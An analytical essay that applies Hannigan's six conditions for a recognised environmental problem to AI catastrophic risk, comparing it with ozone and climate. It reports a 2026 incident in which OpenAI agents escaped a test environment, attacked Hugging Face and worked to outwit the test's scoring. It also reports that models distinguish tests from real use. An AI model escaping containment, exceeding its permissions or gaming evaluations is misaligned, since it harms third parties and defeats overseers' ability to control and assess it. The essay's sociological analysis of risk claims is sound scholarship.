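# Environmental sociology's six conditions for a recognized problem, applied to AI risk

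## How a hazard becomes a public problem: the six conditions

Social constructionism, in the sociology of social problems, is the study of how people come to treat a condition as a public problem, apart from how harmful the condition is. Its unit of study is the claim, a public assertion that a condition is harmful and that something should be done about it. Sociologists call the people and organizations that make claims claims-makers. One standard definition, which *Greenpeace and the online genetically modified food debate in the UK* links to the sociologists Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse, equates a social problem with the activity of groups that press grievances about a "putative" condition. Under that definition, a sociologist could describe a whole campaign without measuring the condition itself.

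Two kinds of water pollution illustrate the approach. In the early 1990s, many Canadian cities released untreated sewage into rivers and bays. The head of the Sierra Legal Defense Fund, an environmental law group, compared the daily volume to 32 oil tankers the size of the Exxon Valdez, which ran aground off Alaska in 1989. The wreck became one of the best-known environmental events of its time, while the sewage received little coverage. Crude oil probably does more damage per litre than sewage, but the sewage also flowed out of sight every day, so reporters had no single event to cover.

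This account is compatible with the harm being real. The criminologist Rob White accepts that objective harms exist, but argues that which ones reach the public depends on "issues entrepreneurs" who mobilize information and opinion. *Framing Environmental Health Decision-Making* extends the point to policy, arguing that exposure data do not create urgency by themselves and that supporters of an issue need a frame (a way of presenting what the issue is about and why it matters) that attracts decision makers and the institutions able to maintain it.

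The University of Toronto sociologist John Hannigan set out a widely cited version of the approach for environmental hazards in his textbook *Environmental Sociology*, first published in 1995. In a passage that Woodgate and Redclift quote from that edition, he says the sociologist's task is to understand why certain conditions come to be seen as problematic and how the people who make a claim win political attention. He takes a deliberately "agnostic stance" on whether the hazards are real, as Katharine Betts (1997) noted in a review of the book.

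### Three tasks: assembling, presenting, contesting

In *Social construction of environmental issues and problems*, a chapter of the textbook's second edition, Hannigan (2006) draws on two older schemes to divide the work of claims-makers into three tasks. Carolyn Wiener, writing on the politics of alcohol, described three overlapping processes through which a public arena forms around a problem: animating it, legitimating it and demonstrating it. William Solesbury proposed that any environmental issue in politics must command attention, claim legitimacy and invoke action.

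Assembling a claim means discovering a condition, naming it, separating it from neighboring problems, and deciding on what grounds it counts as harmful and who should deal with it. This happens mainly in science and relies mainly on scientific proof, since ordinary people rarely have the means to find new hazards such as the thinning of the ozone layer. At Love Canal in Niagara Falls, however, Lois Gibbs and her neighbors were the first to connect their illnesses with buried chemical waste. Acid rain became a contemporary issue after a fisheries inspector in a remote part of Sweden telephoned the researcher Svante Odén about dying fish and acid lakes. Claims at this stage tend to fail when they are vague or ambiguous, or when the evidence conflicts. They also do worse when they depend on a difficult concept, such as "entropy", than when they use one that people grasp easily, such as "extinction".

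Claims-makers present their claims mainly in the mass media, where the proof that counts is moral. To command attention, they have to show that the problem is novel, important and understandable. They also have to make the claim legitimate to the press, government, scientists and the public. Hannigan uses the Canadian seal hunt as an example of moral proof overtaking scientific proof. Data on the size of the herds lost their relevance once activists released photographs of hunters clubbing pups on the ice. The usual pitfalls are low visibility and declining novelty.

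Contesting a claim means fighting for action in politics, where proof is mainly legal. Hannigan, drawing on the political scientist John Kingdon, says that legislators must believe a proposal would work and that it must fit their existing values. Solesbury adds that an issue can get lost at this point if an economic crisis postpones it, someone converts it into a less threatening issue, or officials send it back for further research. Hannigan lists co-optation, issue fatigue and countervailing claims as the main pitfalls, and notes that claims-makers may also have to defend their ownership of the problem against rivals.

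Hannigan expects problems to move through the tasks in a rough order, though he also says that definition and action constantly interweave. His ozone example supports the second point better than the first. He treats a 1988 report from the US agencies NASA and NOAA as the key event that legitimized the ozone claim, because it offered the first hard evidence against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that deplete stratospheric ozone. But the political contest had already produced a treaty restricting CFCs, the Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, before the report supposedly completed the presentation.

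### The six conditions

At the end of the chapter (pp. 77–78), Hannigan names six factors he considers necessary for the successful construction of an environmental problem. He discusses each one and then restates them in a box, which is the source of the words in quotation marks.

1. "Scientific authority for and validation of claims". Hannigan thinks it virtually impossible to turn a condition into a problem without confirming data, which he expects the physical or life sciences to supply.
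2. "Existence of 'popularisers' who can bridge environmentalism and science". A popularizer turns specialist research into a claim that editors, politicians and the public can take up. Some are working scientists, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich, while others, such as the campaigner Jonathon Porritt, know the science second-hand.
3. "Media attention in which the problem is 'framed' as novel and important". Ozone depletion, rainforest loss and global warming all received it. The Canadian sewage did not.
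4. "Dramatisation of the problem in symbolic and visual terms". An image or label condenses a complicated argument into something people can grasp quickly and respond to morally. Greenpeace and its allies did this for logging on Vancouver Island, with photographs of clear-cut hillsides and the label "Brazil of the North".
5. "Economic incentives for taking positive action". Someone must visibly stand to gain. Advocates of protecting biodiversity, for instance, argued that the rainforests held undiscovered medicines. Hannigan warns that a gain for one group may be a cost to another, which then resists.
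6. "Recruitment of an institutional sponsor who can ensure both legitimacy and continuity". An institutional sponsor is an established body that gives a claim legitimacy and keeps it alive when attention falls. At the international level Hannigan points to United Nations agencies and the non-governmental organizations around them.

The box gives the third condition as "novel and important", but the text on the preceding page gives it as "real and important". The difference matters for decades-old claims, which can still be real but are no longer new. Novelty is also a poor predictor of coverage. When scientists announced in 1992 that they had found the saola, a goat-like mammal in Vietnam, the animal became famous in the media almost overnight. The discovery of Rice's whale, the most endangered great whale, drew no comparable news coverage, according to *Discovering the world's most endangered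 great whale species*. "Real and important" is therefore the better wording of the third condition, and novelty is one of the things that help a claim meet it.

Hannigan's textbook has since had a third edition (2014) and a fourth. The publisher's page for the fourth edition lists a chapter with the same title and describes the same model, in which advocates identify, research, promote and argue for environmental issues as claims. The page also describes an effort to reconcile the model with an environmental justice perspective, which stresses inequality and threats to local communities. It does not reprint the six factors, so the wording above comes from the 2006 edition and may differ from the current wording.

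"Necessary" has a precise meaning here. If *S* stands for the success of a claim and *C*₁ to *C*₆ for the conditions, the list amounts to

*S* → (*C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ ∧ *C*₃ ∧ *C*₄ ∧ *C*₅ ∧ *C*₆)

The six conditions are meant to be necessary for a claim to succeed, but not sufficient. One clear success without one of them, such as an economic incentive, would therefore refute the list, while a failure with all six in place would not.

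According to the chapter, a claim that meets all six conditions could still fail because of a powerful counter-claim, a recession, or a remedy that demands too great a change in how people live, among other things. Bettsَ identifies another factor in Hannigan's case studies, a link with social justice, which is not among the six conditions. Hannigan thought the evidence for biodiversity loss was weak, yet the issue became a great success, partly because it was linked with justice for poorer countries. The case also shows that the first condition concerns the authority behind a claim, which can be considerable even when the evidence is weak.

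*What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* gives some support to Hannigan's list from outside the constructionist tradition. It identifies several factors that bring international environmental problems to policymakers: scientists who raise the alarm, campaign groups that simplify and amplify the research, strong media exposure, external shocks, and the backing of international organizations and key states. These overlap heavily with Hannigan's conditions, although money is not among them.

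The evidence for the six conditions is limited, because Hannigan illustrates each one but does not test the list against a sample of successes and failures. An analyst who already knows that a claim succeeded can easily find someone to call its popularizer. Hannigan is also less firm about the sixth condition than the others. Despite the heading, he writes only that there "should" be an institutional sponsor, and he thinks the sponsor matters most once a problem has reached the policy agenda and its advocates want legislation. The sixth condition therefore looks more like a requirement for getting laws passed than for getting noticed.

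### Recognition, action, solution

Any test of the list therefore depends on what counts as success. Hannigan cites Kenneth Gould and colleagues, who observed that environmental movements have been far better at getting onto the political agenda than at getting their policies adopted, especially where those policies would take resources from large businesses or state agencies. Success here has three levels. A claim achieves recognition when it reaches the public agenda, action when binding rules follow, and solution when the harm falls. A stalled claim is one that never achieved recognition, or achieved it but faded before binding rules followed.

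Ozone depletion, which the sociologist Sheldon Ungar compared with climate change, has reached all three. The public knew about it, the Montreal Protocol bound governments to cut CFC production, and CFC levels in the atmosphere have since declined.

Climate change has recognition: it has its own United Nations scientific panel and annual summits, and political parties fight elections over it. Whether it has reached the level of action is debatable. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits, but only for industrialized countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 obliges every party to submit a plan for its emissions, but not to achieve what the plan promises. Governments have not set a binding global ceiling on emissions as they did for CFCs, but some domestic and regional laws are binding, such as the European Union's emissions trading system,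 which fines companies that exceed their allowances. It is harder to argue that climate change has reached the third level, because the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is still rising.

| Year | Ozone depletion | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish their theory that CFCs destroy ozone | |
| 1985 | British scientists report severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica | |
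| 1986 | | James Hansen of NASA testifies to the US Senate on coming warming |
| 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | |
| 1988 | NASA/NOAA report implicates CFCs | Hansen testifies that he is 99 per cent sure warming is not due to chance; UN bodies establish the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| 1990 | Governments agree in London on a full phase-out of CFCs | First IPCC assessment |
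| 1992 | | Governments adopt the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change |
| 1997 | | Governments adopt the Kyoto Protocol |
| 2005 | | Kyoto Protocol enters into force |
| 2015 | | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement |

### Applying the list to AI risk

AI risk here means the claim that advanced AI could cause catastrophe on the scale of society or humanity, including through loss of human control. No published study appears to apply Hannigan's six conditions to it, so the application below is new and its marks are judgments.

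The nearest existing work is by Vassilis Galanos, a researcher in Edinburgh. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos traced how prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs came to present AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, and questioned how much they knew about AI. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos singles out the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who popularized doomsday scenarios with little or no experience of programming AI, and argues that they influenced policy debate. Galanos then discusses Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as a media commentator on existential risk.

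Galanos uses a different theory, the social construction of technology. It is used to study how different social groups interpret a technology and how one interpretation prevails and ends the dispute. The theory can explain whose definition of AI prevailed, but it does not provide a list of requirements that a claim must meet. Galanos's criticism centers on limited expertise. On Hannigan's list, however, a popularizer may know the science second-hand, and limited expertise would count against a claim only under scientific authority, which requires specialists to support the claim.

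Among related work, the closest to Hannigan's tradition is W. W. Norton's *Problem or Panacea?* (2025), a workshop in which Joel Best and Brian Monahan applied their constructionist textbook to the mix of utopian and cataclysmic forecasts about AI. Hannigan's chapter draws many of its questions about claims-makers from Best. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares "sociotechnical imaginaries", visions of risk and progress that shape institutional agendas and funding, and treats believers in existential risk as one camp among several. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) considers whether fears of AI are a moral panic, and argues that stories of catastrophe obscure material conflicts over energy, water, labor and surveillance.

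That last argument affects the marks. Claims about AI compete with one another, so only evidence about catastrophic risk counts toward the marks. A newspaper article on data centers and water use, or a law on deepfakes, does not show that the claim about catastrophe has succeeded. The list also needs one adjustment. Hannigan wanted data from the physical or life sciences, but most of the evidence on AI comes from computer science, so the first condition has to admit experiments on AI systems as well.

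On each condition AI risk receives one of three marks, according to what an observer could find in October 2026.

| Condition | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific authority | A standing scientific assessment endorses the central claim on the basis of measured data | Leading specialists assert the claim, but they divide over it or the data cover only parts of it | Specialists generally reject the claim, or no data bear on it |
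| Popularizers | Identifiable people turn the research into claims that editors and legislators repeat | Such people exist, but reach only a narrow audience | The research stays among specialists |
| Media attention | Major outlets cover the danger over several years as real and important | Coverage comes in short bursts, or mostly treats the danger as speculation | Major outlets rarely cover it |
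| Dramatization | Non-specialists share an image or event that stands for this danger | Images circulate, but none conveys how the danger would arise | The claim remains technical |
| Economic incentives | Firms or governments visibly gain from action on a scale that can offset the losers | Some gain, but those who would lose are much larger | The visible money is all on the side of inaction |
| Institutional sponsor | An established body has a lasting mandate and budget to keep the claim alive | Bodies take up the claim with a temporary or uncertain mandate | No established body takes it up |

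## Scientific authority: what counted as proof for ozone, climate and AI

Hannigan's first condition requires both scientific authority for a claim and validation of it. In the ozone case, validation followed about fourteen years after scientific authority, and governments acted before they had it.

### Ozone: binding rules before proof

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a hypothesis in *Nature* about what happens to CFCs after people release them. Manufacturers liked these chemicals because they were stable, non-toxic and non-corrosive. Molina and Rowland argued that the same stability lets CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone in a cycle:

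Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

This was a prediction, and nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. In *The role of expertise in governance processes*, the sociologist Grundmann describes the next decade as a fight over who had to prove what. In June 1975 the largest American producer, DuPont, promised in a full-page newspaper advertisement to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. It then spent years insisting that no such evidence existed. The computer models were too uncertain to settle the matter. The atmospheric scientist Ralph Cicerone told Congress that an error factor of two meant the problem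 might be half as big as calculated or twice as big. Industry used this uncertainty to argue for waiting, though its critics thought it justified action.

The Clean Air Act of 1977 allowed the United States to regulate on "a reasonable expectation" of harm, without conclusive proof, and the country banned CFCs in uses it considered non-essential, chiefly spray cans. Grundmann stresses that regulators had a hypothesis and model calculations at the time, but no data on actual changes in the atmosphere. Industry complained that the government was regulating a product on "pure theory".

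The first measured damage came in 1985, when Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since measurements began there in the 1950s. Most experts had expected a global loss of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent over a hundred years. No model had predicted anything like the Antarctic loss, so the finding cast doubt on the models but strengthened the case for regulation. Rowland, who had campaigned publicly for a decade, told the *New York Times* that a "computer hypothesis" had become "a current reality".

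The measurements showed that ozone was disappearing, but not why. Some atmospheric scientists suspected changes in the winds over Antarctica, and others suspected solar activity. Researchers took more than two years to establish the explanation, which involved chlorine reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the polar winter. The models had left those reactions out.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before that work was finished. The Antarctic loss was officially not a topic at the negotiations, although Grundmann believes it influenced them. DuPont had signaled in 1986 that it would no longer oppose international controls. While delegates negotiated, research aircraft were flying from southern Chile into the depleted region, where scientists found ozone falling sharply as chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose. They released their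 results after the delegates had signed.

The report from NASA and NOAA followed in March 1988. Hannigan calls it the first hard evidence, which understates the importance of the aircraft measurements made the previous autumn. The report added a long record and an official conclusion. Its panel reanalyzed data from ground stations and satellites and found that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by roughly 2 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986. The loss was small, but it was above populated countries. The panel also concluded that CFCs were mainly responsible for the Antarctic loss. Within weeks, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

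Binding rules therefore preceded proof twice, nationally in the 1970s and internationally in 1987. If "validation" in Hannigan's condition means proof of cause, action on ozone did not require it. The history better fits a weaker reading, in which validation means that credible specialists have published a mechanism and other scientists can check each step. Specialists had published one for ozone loss by 1974, and others could test whether CFCs were accumulating in the air, whether ultraviolet light broke them down, and how fast chlorine destroyed ozone. Regulators in 1977 could not know how large the loss would be, but they knew what to measure to find out.

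### Climate: agreement as a standing procedure

*Ozone and climate*, another article by Grundmann, compares the two cases and finds that scientific agreement on CFCs formed more slowly than agreement on climate and was less complete when governments acted. Governments still accepted ambitious limits on CFCs under considerable uncertainty, but they agreed to far less on climate despite a much broader scientific consensus.

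Much of that consensus came through the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science. Scientists from many countries volunteer to review the published literature for the panel, which does no research of its own. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. According to Grundmann, the panel's architects had learned from ozone to seek one authoritative report instead of several assessments that might contradict one another. Bert Bolin, the first chairman, also wanted wide participation, because many developing countries did not trust assessments made without their own scientists.

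Because the procedure is permanent, the panel can reassess the same question with new data every few years. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC was more cautious than Hansen had been in his 1988 Senate testimony, and expected that scientists would need a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally. In its second, in 1995, it concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. By 2021 it considered it unequivocal that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Readers can see from these reports how confidence grew with the evidence, which is hard to see from the statements of individual scientists.

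Some critics accuse the panel of relying too heavily on models or of orchestrating a consensus. For years, assessments gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued that scientists kept to this range partly to avoid looking uncertain, although they were not very confident in it. Grundmann objects that once people treat science as the final arbiter, any remaining doubt becomes an argument for delay, and opponents of carbon limits learned to demand the proof that American law had not required before restricting spray cans.

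Two cases cannot isolate the effect of consensus. CFCs came from a small number of producers and had substitutes in many uses, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. Climate policy would therefore have been harder at any level of agreement. The comparison shows only that binding rules on ozone did not require proof and that a large consensus was not enough to bring comparable rules on climate.

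### AI risk: what the warnings of specialists are worth

People who say that scientists take AI risk seriously may mean that eminent specialists have warned about it, that surveys have found concern among researchers, or that data confirm the danger. These are different kinds of support, and switching between them in an argument can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The warnings are the easiest to document. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement urging world leaders to treat extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. The warnings became more urgent in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, an AI company. Evan Hubinger, who works there on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance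 that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

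Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI laboratories. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. The interviewees have seen systems that outsiders have not, and several work for companies that would lose money if governments slowed development. But Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

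The ozone dispute shows that a scientist's reputation alone does little to settle a dispute. James Lovelock, whose instrument had first detected CFCs in the open air, was an early opponent of regulating them, so a member of the public in 1975 who relied on scientists' reputations could have ended up on either side.

### What the surveys measured

Researchers can deal with the selection problem by surveying a whole field. The best-known surveys are by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited people who had published in the previous year at six leading venues. About 15 per cent of them, or 2,778 people, took part. Each respondent answered one of three questions about "human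 extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so readers can see how the wording affected the answers.

| Cause named in the question | 2022: mean, median (respondents) | 2023: mean, median (respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7%, 5% (149) | 16.2%, 5% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 20.5%, 10% (162) | 19.4%, 10% (661) |
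| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | 14.4%, 5% (655) |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Loss of control over advanced AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers who answered the narrower question gave higher numbers, and the groups were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the 2023 gap. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Describing a specific way disaster could happen seems to have led researchers to rate it as more likely.

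Grace and colleagues acknowledge such problems. They cite research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and they note that their own respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, which would inflate the results if such people were also more willing to take the survey. Just over half of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 54 per cent judged the alignment problem to be very important or among the most important problems in the field. The survey presented that problem as the argument that an advanced AI "gives you exactly what you ask for" and not what you want.

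AI Impacts collected the answers for its next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580 after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median had doubled in a year to 10 per cent, but the mean had risen only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across all three wordings, 51 per cent of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

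The spread of answers matters more than the average. In that round, a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. Since 72 per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, the commentator Richard Hanania goes too far when he concludes, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field cannot agree on anything. But he has a point about the probability itself. Cicerone's error factor of two applied to a quantity that atmospheric scientists had calculated from a shared mechanism, whereas the middle half of AI researchers' answers span a factor of 25 and are personal judgments.

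A survey from University College London seems to contradict the AI Impacts results. Its researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, while 4.0 per cent named alignment and control and 1.0 per cent named humans losing agency or meaning. These three categories together cover at most 8.4 per cent of answers. Malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and hype (5.1 per cent) were each named more often than existential risk.

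Karanam treats this as a corrective to media coverage of extinction. It does correct any coverage that implies most researchers think about extinction first, but it does not refute the AI Impacts figures, because the surveys measured different things. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still name misinformation, which is already happening, as the greatest worry. The AI Impacts respondents ranked their concerns in much the same order. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

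Two other surveys are weaker evidence than their headline results suggest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, with 272 participants in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to produce catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. But a "catastrophic" outcome could mean a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, far below the scale of AI risk as defined here. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, after the incidents of that summer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and a further 33 per cent somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, the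 poll cannot show whether the incidents changed opinion across the field.

Together, the surveys suggest that a large share of AI researchers do not dismiss the possibility of catastrophe, but that most consider other worries more pressing. This gives the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe some scientific authority, because specialists would not answer this way if they thought it absurd. But expert estimates do not show that the claim is true, and atmospheric chemists did not rely on such estimates to establish the cause of ozone depletion.

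### The published literature and the international assessment

AI risk fares worst in a review of the academic literature. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two major scholarly databases in September 2024 and found 233 records on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. After removing duplicates and papers that dealt with the subject only in passing, they closely read 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found a fragmented discussion with bold and often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophic tipping point would arrive. Many papers defined dangerous AI by inner states such as consciousness or sentience, and one predicted that AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its own mortality.

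Definitions of that sort make the first condition hard to meet, because no agreed test could show whether a machine had reached the dangerous state. Bareis and colleagues go further, arguing that these futures can be neither proven nor disproven, so a reviewer can only assess how plausible the underlying assumptions are. Molina and Rowland's hypothesis was also speculative in 1974, but it predicted quantities that instruments could measure.

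The review's method also limits what it can show about the evidence in 2026. Its search terms included "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", but a paper testing whether a model deceives its supervisors may contain none of those phrases. Much of the technical work appears as preprints and company reports, which the databases generally leave out, and the search took place two years ago. Bareis and colleagues also openly state their own view that speculation about extinction distracts regulators from present harms. Their finding is best read as a damaging judgment on the theoretical literature up to 2024.

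The nearest counterpart to an IPCC assessment is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. It describes loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause this but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously for longer. The report also presented as established that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

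The contributors disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The report does not resolve this disagreement. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may adopt useless measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for strong evidence. Congress faced the same choice over spray cans in 1977.

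Like the IPCC, the report reviews published research for many governments at once, and its regular editions let readers follow changes in the evidence. But in 1990 the IPCC was already certain that a natural greenhouse effect exists and that emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases, though it was uncertain how much warming would follow and when it would become detectable. For AI, the experts disagree about whether the process leading to catastrophe would occur at all.

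### Can tests and incidents do the work of measurements?

Advocates of the claim can now cite an incident as well as arguments. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it.

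The case for treating such findings as the equivalent of ozone measurements starts from theorists' long-standing prediction that a capable system would pursue its assigned goal by means its developers had not authorized, and that a test environment might not contain it. Until July, skeptics could reasonably reply that no one had seen this happen outside a contrived experiment. The Antarctic readings similarly turned a forecast into an observation in 1985, and they too surprised specialists with the scale of what had happened. Governments signed a treaty in 1987 without a settled explanation of the damage, so it would be inconsistent to demand one before acting on AI.

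The most basic reason to resist the comparison is that scientists who measured ozone loss were measuring the harm itself, or something one short and well-understood step from it, since less ozone lets more ultraviolet radiation through. An attack on a company's servers is a crime and a failure of containment, but it is not a partial case of human extinction. To conclude that such attacks could lead to extinction, one must also make assumptions about how capable future systems will become, whether they will pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and whether people would fail to stop them. The incident bears only indirectly on the assumption about goals, because the agents were trying to get a good score.

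The records for AI are also much poorer. Halley Bay had almost three decades of readings from the same place, so Farman and his colleagues could show a decline. AI incidents have no such baseline. A rise in reported cases could mean that systems are becoming more dangerous, that companies are running more agents, or that they are disclosing more incidents. The companies also control most of the evidence. METR and Redwood Research could investigate because OpenAI gave them access, whereas anyone with a suitable instrument could measure ozone from the ground. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, a problem that atmospheric instruments don't have.

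A skeptic might add that the July attack has an ordinary explanation in badly designed scoring and poor isolation, which engineers can fix. Advocates answer that badly specified goals and inadequate containment are what they have been warning about. Both sides can accept every fact in the investigation, so the incident does not settle their disagreement. In 1987 the rival explanations of the ozone hole made different predictions about the chemistry inside it, and the aircraft could check them. A similar check would be possible for AI if researchers outside the companies could repeat the same tests on successive generations of systems. If the ordinary explanation is right, unauthorized behavior should become rarer as engineers correct their mistakes. If it persisted or worsened as systems became more capable, despite those corrections, the case for the catastrophic claim would be considerably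 stronger.

Even then, the evidence would concern the steps toward catastrophe. Scientists could observe the start of ozone depletion while there was still time to reverse it. A permanent loss of human control could not be reversed, so evidence of it would come too late to use. This is a reason to judge the claim by its intermediate steps, as American regulators did with CFCs, but it does not make the evidence for those steps any stronger.

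AI risk **partly meets** the condition of scientific authority. Leading specialists assert the claim and a recurring international assessment takes it seriously, but the assessment does not endorse the central claim, and the measured data cover only some of its steps. By the same standard, ozone depletion would also have only partly met the condition when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, since scientists had measured the loss but not yet agreed on its cause. Partly meeting the condition therefore does not rule out binding rules. However, the ozone negotiators had an agreed quantity to monitor and a chemical to restrict, and AI researchers have not yet settled on an equivalent of either.

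## Popularizers: who carried the science to the public

Hannigan's second condition is that someone must carry the science out of the journals. Without popularizers, he writes, a discovery would stay "a fascinating but esoteric piece of research". The theory that CFCs destroy ozone, for example, could have stayed known only to readers of *Nature*. Hannigan compares popularizers to entrepreneurs who package claims for an audience.

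A popularizer picks the part of the research that outsiders have reason to care about, simplifies it and adds a demand. Campaigners against CFCs focused on spray cans, told people that their deodorant could damage the ozone layer, and demanded a ban.

Simplifying science for the public can change how certain a finding sounds. Besel (2013), in *Accommodating Climate Change Science*, explains this with a five-step scale of certainty from the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, which runs from open speculation to facts that everyone takes for granted. Scientists writing for one another mostly stay between these extremes, using words such as "may" and "could". Popular accounts tend to drop these qualifications and put the result before the method, so a finding sounds more certain even without new data. But Besel also cites research on news about cancer studies, in which articles that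 included caveats made both the scientists and the journalists seem more trustworthy, so caveats do not always weaken a message.

Hannigan's two types of popularizer are working scientists, such as the biologist Edward Wilson, who made the case for protecting biodiversity, and activist authors with second-hand knowledge, such as Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer who campaigned against genetic engineering. Scientists bring authority but can lose standing among colleagues by campaigning. Activist authors face less of that risk, but opponents can more easily dismiss them as unqualified.

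### Rowland's campaign against CFCs

Rowland belonged to the first type. He lectured around the country, and an obituary by Boise State Public Radio (2012) calls him the public face of the issue at many congressional hearings. According to Grundmann, he and his allies first proposed replacing CFCs in spray cans, and the call for a complete ban came later. The first demand was well chosen because millions of people used spray cans every day and could easily give them up. *The Public and Climate* (Weart, 2018) recounts that citizens wrote to their representatives and boycotted the cans. A survey found that nearly three-quarters of Americans had heard of the issue, and Congress acted within three years of the original paper.

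The demand also took Rowland beyond chemistry. When members of Congress asked him to rank economic and ecological concerns, he said that economic dislocation should have "minimal weight" compared with possible harm to the environment, a judgment that measurements of chlorine could not establish. Grundmann notes that scientists on all sides of the dispute faced such questions, including who should bear the burden of proof, and could hardly avoid taking a position on them.

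Rowland faced a backlash for his campaign. Almost no university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade, according to the New Statesman (2012). The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* reported that CFC industry officials followed him to colleges and press conferences, where some asked hostile questions, and that people at hearings and academic meetings suggested he was a publicity seeker.

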